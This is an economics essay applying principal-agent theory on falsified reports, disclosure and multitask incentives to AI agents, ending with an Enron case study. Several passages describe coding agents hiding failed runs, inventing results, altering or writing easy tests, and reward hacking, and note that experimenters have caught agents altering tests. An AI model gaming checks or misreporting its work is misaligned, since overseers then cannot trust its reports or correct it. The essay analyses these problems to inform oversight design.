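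An earlier version of the paper (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) illustrates this with emissions tests. Half of all cars miss the standard by 3 points, a quarter beat it by 1 and a quarter beat it by 3. Faking one point costs the maker a fifth of what approval is worth. If the regulator passes every car that appears to beat the standard by at least 1 point, the maker of a car that misses it fakes 4 points to pass, at a cost of 0.8 times the value of approval. If she requires 3 points instead, that maker would have to fake 6, which would cost 1.2 times the value of approval, so it doesn't cheat. The maker of a car that beats the standard by 1 fakes the 2 points it needs, at a cost of 0.4 times the value of approval. The regulator then approves exactly the cars that truly beat the standard, although half of the makers she approves have cheated.

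The regulator can do this only while she can set the pass mark high enough that forging a pass isn't worthwhile for makers of dirty cars, and the mark can't exceed the best score a car could have. When forging costs less, she has to approve some dirty cars at random so that their makers have less to gain by cheating, and when it costs less still, she also has to reject some clean ones. Suppose that cases are either good or bad, that the regulator would reject everything without a test, and that making a bad case look good costs a fraction c of the value of approval. The best test then passes good cases with probability c and never passes bad ones, because a forger can then gain no more than the forgery costs. At c = 0.1, she rejects nine good cases in ten. At c = 0, the test is useless, and a regulator approves everything or nothing depending on what she believed beforehand.

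Reports remain informative even when forging costs the agent nothing, if the regulator can observe how much the agent forges. An implausible pattern of results across many cases may be enough, so she doesn't have to catch individual forgeries. Perez-Richet and Skreta propose a test with many grades, in which more of the passing grades lose their value as the estimated amount of forging rises, so the agent's cheating devalues its own good grades. With two kinds of result, the regulator keeps at least half of what she would gain from perfect information. That guarantee depends on a good estimate of the agent's overall rate of forging, which she can't get from the reports alone unless she has some idea of what honest results would look like.

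Frankel and Kartik recommend a gentler adjustment for a principal who, unlike competing employers, can commit to underusing manipulable data. In the mixed group of workers from the last section, competing employers put a weight of 1/3 on reports, while a single employer who could commit to a weight in advance would choose about 0.29. The reports would then remove slightly more of the uncertainty about ability (34.8 per cent instead of 33.3), and the cost workers incur by forging would fall by about a quarter. She would have to keep to 0.29 even though, once the less inflated reports arrived, a weight of about 0.36 would forecast ability best.

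### What generative AI does to the cost of forging

Economists have so far written more about AI helping principals than about AI helping agents. In *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, Zhang (2025) models AI as giving the principal signals about the agent's skill and effort, and assumes that the agent can't manipulate them. Zhang then relaxes this assumption and concludes that contracts can deter manipulation if its costs or penalties are high enough. The simulations provide no evidence on whether those costs or penalties would stay high enough if the agent had the same technology.

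Generative AI lowers some parts of k more than others. Kartik lists three sources of lying costs: penalties after an audit, the time and resources spent falsifying the numbers, and people's dislike of lying. Perez-Richet and Skreta add damage to reputation and the loss from departing from what one would otherwise have done. Generative AI mainly reduces the work of forgery, such as writing a plausible log or inventing consistent figures. It doesn't change the fine, but an AI agent doesn't pay fines, so a penalty has to reach it through its training, its owner or its continued use. A dislike of lying might survive in an AI agent as a trained reluctance, but a developer can weaken that by accident, and a principal can't tell from the reports how strong it is.

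How the remaining cost depends on the size of the lie also matters. If forgery costs nothing and the expected penalty is the same for a large lie as for a small one, an agent that lies at all does best to tell the lie that pays most. The principal can then deter lying only by keeping the gap between the highest and lowest pay no larger than the expected penalty. For example, if a lie carries a 2 per cent chance of losing 10, the gap can be at most 0.2, however steeply pay rises in between.

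Forgers also risk contradicting records they can't see, however quickly and fluently they write. In one of Clausen's examples, a website that fakes clicks on an advertisement doesn't know what the advertiser has already recorded about the supposed visitor, so it can't tell how suspicious the click will look. An invented invoice carries a similar risk if the supplier keeps its own books. How hard a document is to forge then depends on how many records outside the agent's reach would have to agree with it.

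Easier forging could make some reports easier to correct. If everyone uses the same tools, agents may come to differ less in their skill at forging, and those differences are what misled the employers in the mixed group. While only some agents have the tools, though, the differences are larger. A more uniform k also doesn't help with reports that have a maximum value, because the exaggerators all end up at that maximum.

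AI also makes honest work cheaper, which can outweigh the fall in k. Suppose effort costs ae²/2 instead of e²/2, where a smaller a means cheaper work. The best slope becomes k/(a + k), which depends only on the cost of forging relative to working. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, starting from a = k = 1, the slope stays at 0.5 and the surplus rises tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5. If forging becomes a hundred times cheaper and work only ten times, the slope drops to 0.09, but the surplus still rises to about 0.45, compared with 5 if reports were honest. The principal is then better off than before AI, but she gets 91 per cent less than she would with honest reports. If she compares her results only with last year's, she will probably think her reports are working well.

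## Withholding evidence and forging it

An agent can falsify some evidence before the principal sees it, but can only show or withhold other evidence. A job applicant, for example, can leave a bad exam certificate at home but can't easily print a better one. Economists call it verifiable disclosure when an agent shows evidence that it could have withheld but not forged. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, an agent gains nothing by withholding such evidence.

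### Five grades and a sceptical reader

Suppose a contractor's work has a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The contractor has an inspector's certificate stating the grade and can show it or withhold it. Customers pay an amount equal to the grade they expect.

If no contractor showed a certificate, customers would pay everyone 3, the average grade. A contractor with a 5 does better by showing it. The silent contractors then have grades from 1 to 4, which average 2.5, so those with a 4 show theirs too. That lowers the average among the rest to 2, so those with a 3 disclose. The average drops to 1.5, and those with a 2 disclose. Only the contractors with a 1 stay silent, and customers pay 1 to anyone without a certificate. In this process, called unraveling, customers treat silence as bad news until nearly everyone discloses.

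Vague statements don't help the seller either. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples who never lies but can choose how much to tell. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The result holds even for a monopolist whom the customers will never deal with again.

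Milgrom (1981) proves in *Good News and Bad News* that a salesman can't gain by hiding what he knows from buyers who understand his strategy. He can always show everything he knows, so he never accepts an estimate of his product below the one that full disclosure would produce. The buyers' estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high either.

The argument requires that agents can't forge the evidence, that they can show it for free, that readers know they have it, and that readers are sceptical of agents who withhold it. When all four conditions hold, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

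### When showing evidence has a cost

Disclosure can be expensive because the agent has to pay an auditor or because competitors would learn something useful. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia introduced this case in the early 1980s, and Kevin Smith of Stanford works through it in his lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. An agent discloses only if its result exceeds the readers' estimate for silent agents by at least the cost of disclosure. If results are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, agents hide every result below 0.2. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. The agents would prefer to commit to never disclosing, because readers are right on average either way and disclosure only adds a cost.

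Evidence also takes the reader time to evaluate. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could prove her skill only by teaching the patient several years of medicine. She could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't check that. A manager who receives a thousand pages of records from a coding agent has a similar problem, and will probably read the summary instead.

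### When the agent may have nothing to show

A coding agent that reports no test results may have run the tests and failed them, or may never have run them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the same uncertainty in companies to explain why managers withhold forecasts whose disclosure would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager has no information with probability p and can't prove it, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is withholding bad news.

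With results spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate how much stays hidden. Let T be the result at which an agent is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Agents with evidence of a better result disclose it. The silent group contains a fraction p of all agents who have no evidence, with an average result of 1/2, and a fraction (1 − p)T who are hiding something, with an average of T/2. A reader's best estimate for a silent agent is therefore

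[p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T].

An agent at T is indifferent, so this estimate must equal T. Multiplying out gives

(1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0,

and the positive solution is

T = (√p − p)/(1 − p) = √p/(1 + √p).

When the chance p that an agent has no evidence is 0.2, agents hide every result below 0.31, and when p is 0.5, they hide every result below 0.41. Even when p is only 1 per cent, they hide the bottom 9 per cent of results. But the threshold T never exceeds 0.5, so agents with above-average evidence always show it.

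When p is 0.2, about 45 per cent of agents are silent, and over half of those are hiding a bad result. Those hiding bad results average about 0.15, but readers credit them with 0.31. The agents with no evidence average 0.5 but also get 0.31, because the others' silence lowers readers' estimate of every silent agent.

A principal can reduce p by making sure that the evidence exists. If a company requires its coding agent to run a fixed set of tests after every change, it knows that the agent almost certainly has results to report. If this lowers p from 0.2 to 0.01, the hidden range shrinks from 31 to 9 per cent.

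Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug trials, since outsiders don't know when the results will arrive. He doubts that it explains silence about earnings, because managers almost always know something about them. Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma also found in 2020 that managers announce bad news more often than these models predict. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear lawsuits if they stay quiet.

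### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Laboratory evidence suggests that many people are too trusting when others withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender decided whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acted on what the sender had shown. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

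In the five-grade example, suppose customers make this mistake and pay 2.2 to a contractor who shows no certificate. Contractors graded 1 or 2 then stay silent, while those graded 3 or higher still disclose. The silent contractors have an average grade of 1.5, so customers overpay them by an average of 0.7. Customers might notice the pattern if they learned the true grade after every job, but a manager who never finds out which unreported tests failed gets no such feedback.

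Readers' scepticism can also depend on what they want to believe. Hagenbach and Saucet found this in *Motivated Skepticism* by varying whether the hidden information concerned the readers themselves and whether they preferred the sceptical interpretation. A manager who persuaded her company to buy an AI agent may be slow to suspect that it leaves out its failures.

### When agents can forge the evidence

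Formally, withholding and forging differ in which messages an agent can send. In the notation of Frechette (2017), an agent whose true state is θ can send only θ or nothing if information is verifiable, and can send any message if it is unverifiable.

Suppose every contractor can print a grade 5 certificate for free. All of them do, so customers pay 3 for a contractor with a grade 5 certificate, just as they would if certificates didn't exist. Customers can no longer protect themselves by being sceptical of contractors who show no certificate, because every contractor shows one.

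Now suppose that only one contractor in ten can forge, regardless of true grade, and customers can't tell which ones. The forgers all show a 5. About 29 per cent of grade 5 certificates are then false, and customers pay 4.29 to a contractor who shows one. The contractors who really earned a 5 lose 0.71 each. Those with a 2, 3 or 4 who can't forge still disclose their grades, and those who stay silent still earn 1, so unraveling continues below the top grade. If more than one contractor in six could forge and all the forgers showed a 5, a 5 would be worth less than a genuine 4. Some forgers would therefore show a 4 instead, and customers could no longer fully trust that grade either.

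When customers distrust silent contractors, they also increase the reward for forging. If customers naively paid silent contractors 3, a contractor with a 1 would gain 2 by showing a forged 5 that customers believed. If they paid silent contractors only 1, the same forgery would gain 4. A principal who starts treating missing evidence as failure may therefore get less withholding and more forgery, unless forging costs enough to outweigh the larger gain.

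Grossman's remedy for unsupported claims is a warranty, and buyers should treat a claim without one as if the seller had said nothing. Where quality is too hard to check, the warranty can cover something easier to observe. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but can see whether it breaks down. A company that sells a coding agent could promise a refund if a fault the agent claimed to fix comes back within a month. If the agent can't hide the fault's return, that return is an exogenous signal, and the buyer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of the repair.

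### Claims that only some agents can make

Between these extremes, an agent can often exaggerate its result, but only within limits. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled this by letting the messages available to an agent depend on its true characteristics. They asked when the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, whatever a principal can achieve with a complicated scheme, she can also achieve with one in which agents tell the truth.

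It can fail when agents can tell only some lies. Suppose work can be poor, fair or good. An agent can make poor work look fair and fair work look good, but can't make poor work look good. The principal wants to pay a bonus for fair and good work. If she pays everyone who reports either, agents with poor work report that it is fair and collect the bonus. If she pays only for reports of good work, agents with fair work exaggerate and collect the bonus, while those with poor work can't. She then pays exactly the agents she wanted to pay, but only by giving some of them a reason to lie. The emissions regulator who set a higher pass mark did much the same.

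As in Clausen's example, this works only because agents can't chain one lie to another. A principal using an authored signal therefore needs to know which false reports the agent can make at each level of real performance. For example, an AI agent that has repaired nothing may be able to write an excellent summary but unable to make a program pass tests it can't edit.

### One report from many runs

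An AI agent can repeat a task many times before reporting on it. If a company asks an agent to develop a method for forecasting sales, the agent might report only its best run or invent a run. Experiments on AI agents have looked for both omissions and false claims, which call for different remedies.

Reporting only the best run, like publishing only the best of 27 model variants, does little harm if the reader knows how many runs or variants there were. In a second version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only some of the salesman's observations. He shows them the most favourable ones, and they assume the rest are no better than the worst one he showed.

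Leaving out failures does more damage because it hides the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time needs ten runs, on average, to collect five successes, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs fifty. Both can then report five successes and no failures. Fifty trials might take a human researcher months, but an AI agent may be able to finish them overnight. A more careful agent that succeeded in 50 of 100 runs could delete only 38 of the failures and report a believable success rate of 81 per cent. Readers who suspect this will also doubt an agent that ran only a few trials and reported them all.

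A rule of full disclosure, which requires the agent to report every run, solves both problems if someone can check that the list is complete. Milgrom states that his main result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He leaves open what happens when the buyer cannot verify the number of observations.

Advance registration makes this check easier. The agent announces the number of runs and the measure of success before it starts, so the reader can see if a run is missing and treat it as a failure. But the agent may also carry out runs it never announced. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then privately run more and choose which outcomes to disclose. If the reader is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by disclosing selectively, the sender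 can't do as well as it would if it could bind itself fully. With AI agents, readers are likely to be very uncertain about this, because extra runs are so cheap. A principal who controls the computing budget can reduce the uncertainty by paying only for the registered runs.

Neither rule prevents an agent from inventing runs. An agent that has to report ten results can make up all ten, and registration may give it more reason to do so because missing results count against it. To detect an invented run, the principal needs a record that the agent doesn't control, such as an execution log of the agent's actions kept by the surrounding software. The log can also reveal runs that the agent left out. But if the agent can edit the log, or run trials on a machine that the log doesn't cover, the principal still has to trust the agent's report.

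## Agents who shape what gets measured

With an execution log that the agent can't edit, the principal can detect invented runs but can't tell whether the agent spent its time on the right things. A coding agent can repair every fault that the tests cover, neglect everything else, and still write a report that is entirely true. Economists call this a multitask problem, and it gets worse when the agent also decides what the tests cover.

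### Strong incentives on one part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, so they preferred a fixed wage. The critics can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

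The proof concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. He can measure whether she finishes on time but not how carefully she works. She is happy to work a certain number of hours, say ten, for a flat wage, and doesn't mind how she divides them. Suppose the job is worth $100 times the square root of (hours on care × hours on speed). On a flat wage, he asks for five hours of each and gets a job worth $500. If he adds any bonus for finishing on time, an hour on speed earns her more than an hour on care, so she moves all her hours to speed and the job is worth nothing. The flat wage is therefore best even if she doesn't mind risk.

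This result depends on strong assumptions: the contractor works without a bonus, her two tasks compete for the same hours, and a job done without care is worthless. If the tasks compete less, some bonus is worthwhile. Suppose each unit of either task is worth 1, an amount t of either task alone costs the agent t²/2, and each unit of one task raises the cost of a further unit of the other by c. Suppose also that the agent does some unmeasured work unpaid. Leaving risk aside, Holmström and Milgrom's formula then gives a best slope of 1 − c on the measured task. The best slope is 0.5 when c is 0.5. When the tasks help each other and c is −0.5, it is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself. A coding agent could be in either position, because writing tests may help it find faults but a fixed computing budget makes all its tasks compete.

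Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Strong incentives on sales are safe for a franchisee because she, unlike a manager, bears the loss if she neglects the restaurant's long-term value. Other differences between people who buy a franchise and people who take a salary could also explain the pattern.

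Firms can also hire people who care about what the firm can't measure. Chaigneau (2026) finds that firms do best with managers who lean towards the poorly measured part of the job, because the firm can then attach strong incentives to the rest. An AI agent's developer would have to instil that preference in training, and the principal couldn't confirm from the measured results that the agent had it.

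### The angle between value and measure

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises a performance measure by how distorted it is and how much risk it carries. Distortion corresponds to the angle θ between two arrows on a graph with one axis for each task. One arrow, d, shows what a unit of each task is worth to the principal, and the other, y, shows how much a unit of each task raises the score.

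If each task costs the agent half its square, an agent paid b per point does b times y₁ of the first task and b times y₂ of the second. The surplus is

b(d·y) − b²|y|²/2,

where d·y = d₁y₁ + d₂y₂ and |y| is the arrow's length. The best slope is b = d·y/|y|², which leaves a surplus of

(|d|²/2) cos²θ.

In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) derives this formula and credits Baker with using the cosine.

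For example, an agent might divide its effort between repairing faults, which is worth 1 per unit, and tidying code that nobody runs, which is worth nothing. Each unit of repair adds 1 point to the score, and each unit of tidying adds g points.

| Angle θ | Points for tidying, g | Best slope b | Repair | Tidying | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.375 |
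| 45° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 1.73 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.125 |

A turn of 60 degrees eliminates three quarters of the surplus, even with the best possible slope. A principal who kept b at 1 would get 1 unit of repair and 1.73 of tidying at a total cost of 2, for a surplus of −1. As with a misjudged falsification cost, the worst losses occur when the principal attaches strong incentives to a measure that she wrongly trusts.

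A measure can also be off by 45 degrees because it leaves out a valuable task. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) gives an example in which two tasks are equally valuable but the score counts only one, which halves the surplus. The tasks don't compete, so the principal loses only the work she fails to reward, whereas the homeowner lost care he would have had without the bonus.

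Gibbons also warns, drawing on Baker's work, that a measure isn't necessarily good just because it moves with value. A division's earnings and the firm's share price both fall in a recession, so they may be closely correlated, yet a manager paid on earnings will still neglect the long term. Likewise, the share of tests passed may have tracked software quality in past projects because difficult projects did badly on both. That correlation is little help in predicting what an agent will do once the pass rate decides whether its work is accepted.

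The angle can mislead when tasks interact or differ in difficulty. In Budde's example, only the first task has value, but the score counts both equally. The angle implies that half the surplus is lost, but the true loss is a quarter, because each task makes the other easier and even an ideal agent would do some of both. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best measure tilts towards tasks that are easy for the agent rather than aligning with value.

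### Falsification as a second task

In the model of falsified reports, work and falsification are two tasks, and only work has value. They differ in cost, so the angle formula needs the kind of rescaling that Budde describes. Let z = √k × m, so that falsification costs z²/2, just as effort costs e²/2. The report becomes

r = e + z/√k.

Falsification therefore plays the part of tidying, with g = 1/√k, and

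cos²θ = 1/(1 + 1/k) = k/(1 + k).

The best surplus is half of this, as before. The report is 45 degrees off when k = 1, 60 degrees when k = 1/3 and 84 degrees when k = 0.01. The angle approaches 90 degrees as forging becomes free.

Holmström and Milgrom remark in a footnote that manipulation can take the place of luck in their model and lead to the same incentives. The formulas here show the same equivalence. The best slope was 1/(1 + ρσ²) with luck and is 1/(1 + 1/k) with falsification, so 1/k simply replaces ρσ². An outsider who sees a firm paying weak bonuses therefore can't tell whether it is worried about bad luck or forged reports. The remedies differ, because averaging results over a longer period reduces the effect of luck, but a steady forger inflates the average too.

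### When the agent picks the measure

Mechanics in the auto-repair shops of the retailer Sears told customers what needed repairing and earned commission on the profit from the repairs customers authorised. They misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the commission plan in 1992. The repairs and payments were real, so an auditor checking them against the books would have found nothing false. Managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, shifted shipments between periods and paid for services in advance. Gibbons quotes both cases.

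A coding agent can also influence the measures used to judge it. It can split one change into ten pull requests if someone counts pull requests, choose which indicators appear on a dashboard, or write tests that are easy to pass.

The geometry predicts that an agent will choose the measure with the longest arrow, whatever its direction, because that measure yields the most points for a given effort. With a fixed slope b, the agent earns b²|y|²/2 after its own costs, where |y| is the arrow's length. In the table, the arrow at 60 degrees is twice as long as the one at 0 degrees. Suppose the principal sets b = 1 and a fixed sum of −0.5, expecting the score to count only repair. If the agent substitutes the 60-degree measure, it gains 1.5 instead of nothing, and the principal ends at −2.5 instead of 0.5.

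The agent can distort the measure without aiming to, by choosing the tests that are easiest to pass. A test that checks nothing is easier to pass than one that checks the repair. If the most demanding tests were the easiest to pass, the agent would choose those instead.

Timing also matters, because a principal who sees the 60-degree measure before she fixes the terms can lower the slope to 0.25 and keep a surplus of 0.125. She can't do this if she has already agreed to accept any change that passes its tests and the agent then writes the tests. She can avoid the problem by approving the tests before the work starts, provided the agent can't alter them later, and experimenters have caught some agents altering tests.

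Agents can also spend effort trying to sway the principal's decision, which Milgrom called influence activities in 1988. Employees spend time on their case that they could have spent on their work, as did the factory staff at Ahlstrom who wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. Milgrom proposed that managers limit their own discretion so that employees have less to gain by lobbying. A manager who accepts code only under fixed rules gives an agent less reason to polish its summary, but she also ignores anything useful in the summary.

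A principal can also restrict what the agent may do. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict side activities most where the main work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to selling. By the same reasoning, a principal should most tightly restrict a coding agent's edits to tests when she has no other way to judge the code. Unfortunately, those are often the projects where she most needs the agent's help writing tests.

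### When more measures help

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie extended this model to several measures in 1994. A second measure can correct the direction of the first even if the second is more distorted. Suppose the report rises by 1 for each unit of work or falsification, while an indicator outside the agent's control, such as a count of edits to test files, rises by 1 for each unit of work and by 3 for each unit of falsification. The principal pays 1.5 for each point on the report and deducts 0.5 for each point on the indicator. A unit of work then earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and a unit of falsification earns 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The surplus returns to 0.5 however easy falsification is.

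She needs to know the proportions to do this, and the agent's pay depends more on luck. If both measures contain independent random errors of the same size, the variance of the agent's pay is 2.5 times what it would be if she paid 1 for the report alone. The correction also fails if the agent can hide its edits, because falsifying the indicator then becomes a third task.

More reports can help even when the agent writes all of them. Suppose it writes n reports, must falsify each one separately at a cost of km²/2, and is paid b/n for each point on each report. It still does b units of work, but the total cost of falsification falls from b²/(2k) to b²/(2nk), as if there were a single report that cost n times as much to falsify. With k = 0.01, the best surplus rises from 0.005 with one report to 0.045 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred.

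The benefit disappears if every report uses the same invented figure, as with the ten dashboards mentioned earlier. Separate reports come closer to this case when a language model can produce a whole set of matching records at once.

The principal can also ask someone else to produce the additional measures. Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* compares a principal who pays for new measures herself with one who delegates this to a supervisor. Delegation is better whenever the free measure is misaligned enough, at least for a risk-neutral agent with limited funds. Reports that an agent can easily forge are badly misaligned, which would favor delegation, but the supervisor is also an agent whose work the principal has to judge.

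### What a reward leaves out

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI in 2019. An employer who pays a worker to carry boxes across a room doesn't have to tell her not to knock over a vase on the way. The worker already knows this, and social norms and courts fill many such gaps in human contracts. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase unless its designers give it one.

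In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled an AI system that divides limited resources among several things a person values but is rewarded for only some of them. The system keeps moving resources from what the reward omits to what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived conditions under which this lowers the person's utility without limit.

How much the person loses depends on how badly they need what the reward left out. Suppose the system divides 2 units of a resource between x, which its reward includes, and y, which its reward omits. It behaves the same way whichever of the following utility functions the person has. If utility is √x + √y, an even split gives 2 and complete neglect of y gives 1.41, a loss of 29 per cent. If it is √(xy), as in the contractor's case, neglect reduces it from 1 to 0. If it is ln x + ln y, an even split gives 0, but utility falls without limit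 as y approaches 0, reaching about −3.9 when y is 0.01 and −8.5 when y is 0.0001.

A claim of unlimited loss assumes that the reward omits something essential, that the system can reduce that quantity almost to nothing, and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people could do better by revising the reward along the way. But a person has to notice that the omitted quantity is falling before she can add it to the reward, and she may not notice if the system also writes the reports on it.

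### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any optimised AI agent, however it was trained, will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. In their model, the agent divides a fixed budget among many qualities. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent follows the evaluation rather than the principal's aims, which training has partly instilled.

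However, the loss can be small. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each grows with the square root of the effort put into it, and the evaluation rewards only one, at its true value. With λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the rewarded quality, and the principal loses about 5 per cent of the achievable value. With λ = 0.9, that share rises to 99 per cent and the loss to 23 per cent.

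Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds a quality to check. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 19 qualities and 100 tools give at least 1,090. An evaluator who can run two checks per tool could cover everything with 10 tools, but at most 18 per cent with 100. They conclude that reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task, becomes more severe "without bound".

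Their proof doesn't establish this. It shows that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete, and then assumes that the distortion grows as coverage falls. In the square-root example, extended to many equally valuable qualities, the share of value lost doesn't keep growing:

| Share of qualities covered | Value lost, λ = 0.5 | Value lost, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% | 42% |
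| 1% | 0.5% | 23% |

When the evaluation covers very little, the agent soon gets diminishing returns on the few rewarded qualities, and it divides its remaining effort according to what it learned in training about the principal's aims. If it had learned nothing about them (λ = 1, which the paper excludes), the principal would lose 90 per cent at 1 per cent coverage and nearly everything as coverage approached zero. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the agent gives any weight to qualities that nobody checks.

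One could reply to Wang and Huang that a single score could judge the whole result without listing every interaction. They answer that such a score gives the agent feedback in only one dimension. But Budde's formula also uses a single score, and nothing is lost when that score points in the same direction as value. The amount of gold the mine owner receives, for example, is one number that reflects every skill the miner used. Such a score may be hard to find for software, and if the agent supplies the data behind it, the agent can change the direction in which the score points.

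Wang and Huang also propose comparing the evaluation's weight on each quality with the principal's before deployment, to estimate which qualities an agent will neglect. If an evaluation gives twice the proper weight to pleasing the user and half the proper weight to accuracy, they would expect flattery. But a developer can't calculate these weights in advance for an agent that writes its own tests, because the agent sets some of them as it works.

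Finally, Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent puts all its resources into the work until it reaches some level of capability, then starts to spend some of them on making its work harder to evaluate. Above that level, further capability could leave the principal worse off. They offer only a partial argument for such a threshold. In the falsification models, a threshold exists when every unit of forgery costs the same, but not when the cost is km²/2. A more capable agent could cross it simply because its cost of forging had fallen.

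## Enron and WorldCom: managers who wrote their own results

At the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, a few senior managers could easily change the reported results. Shareholders, lenders and directors used those results to decide whether to keep the managers and how much money to trust them with. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 and WorldCom on 21 July 2002. Investigators then went through the companies' e-mails and ledgers and produced an unusually full record of how the managers had changed the results.

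### Enron's forecasts, loans and partnerships

Enron traded gas and electricity under contracts that could run for many years. It used mark-to-market accounting, in which a company values a contract at current prices and immediately records any gain as profit. A company can value a contract that ends next month using market prices, but few markets quote electricity prices twenty years ahead, so Enron used its own models to value long contracts.

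Suppose a company agrees to supply a million units of electricity a year for twenty years at $50 a unit. If its model forecasts a cost of $45 a unit, the company records a profit of $100 million on signing, ignoring interest. If someone lowers the forecast to $40, the profit doubles. The customer hasn't paid anything yet, and nobody can prove the forecast wrong for years. The eventual payments are an exogenous signal, but they arrive long after the company has paid the bonuses.

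Profits of this kind come without cash, so an analyst might have noticed that Enron's profit was higher than the cash from its operations. Enron raised the cash figure with prepaid trades, or prepays. In a simplified version, a bank pays Enron $100 million today for oil that Enron will deliver in a year. Enron also agrees to buy the same amount of oil back from the bank on that date for $106 million. The two deliveries cancel out, so Enron has borrowed $100 million at 6 per cent, whatever happens to the price of oil.

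Investigators for the U.S. Senate (2002) found that Enron had raised $8 billion or more through prepays since 1995. A later U.S. Senate report describes these deals, which Enron made with Citigroup and Chase, as huge loans disguised as energy trades. Enron recorded the debt as a trading liability and the proceeds as cash from operations. According to an internal memo of August 1997, the prepays were meant to help Enron meet its cash flow objectives.

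Enron couldn't alter the banks' own records of these loans. But U.S. Senate investigators found that the banks understood the accounting, helped with it in return for fees and other business, and kept the deals quiet as Enron wished. Information that an agent can't alter doesn't help the principal if the people who hold it profit from keeping it private.

Enron also did business with partnerships called LJM, which its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran, so he had an interest on both sides of each deal. Some of these deals were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments in other companies. Suppose Enron owns $100 million of shares in another company, and a separate entity promises to cover any fall in their value. If the shares drop to $40 million, Enron can report no loss, because the entity owes it $60 million. But if the entity's only asset is $80 million of Enron's own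 stock, and that stock halves in price, the entity can pay only $40 million of the $60 million it owes.

A committee of Enron's board, led by the director William Powers, investigated the partnerships and delivered its *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (2002) on 1 February 2002. The committee concluded that executives had used the partnerships to inflate profits by almost $1 billion in the year before the collapse, according to The New York Times' *Enron Panel Finds Inflated Profits and Few Controls* (2002). CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the committee as saying that many of the largest deals apparently served to improve the accounts and had no real economic purpose. Fastow made $30 million from the partnerships.

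Almost everyone who might have warned investors depended on Enron's managers for information or income. The board approved the structure that let Fastow run the partnerships. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, signed off on the accounts. Credit rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade, meaning a low risk of default, until 28 November 2001, four days before the bankruptcy. The court-appointed examiner, Neal Batson, later found that the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had failed to respond to red flags about such entities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

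*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with blowing the whistle on Enron. In September 2000, the newspaper questioned how much of the energy traders' profit consisted of gains that they had estimated but not yet received. Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom many people think of as the whistleblower, wrote her anonymous letter to Lay in August 2001. *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2001) reproduces a legal review of her concerns, which included Fastow's conflict of interest and the effect of Enron's falling share price on the entities. Enron survived for fourteen months after the newspaper raised its question. By the time it ran out of credit, it had been presenting loans as operating cash for about six years.

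### WorldCom's 42 per cent

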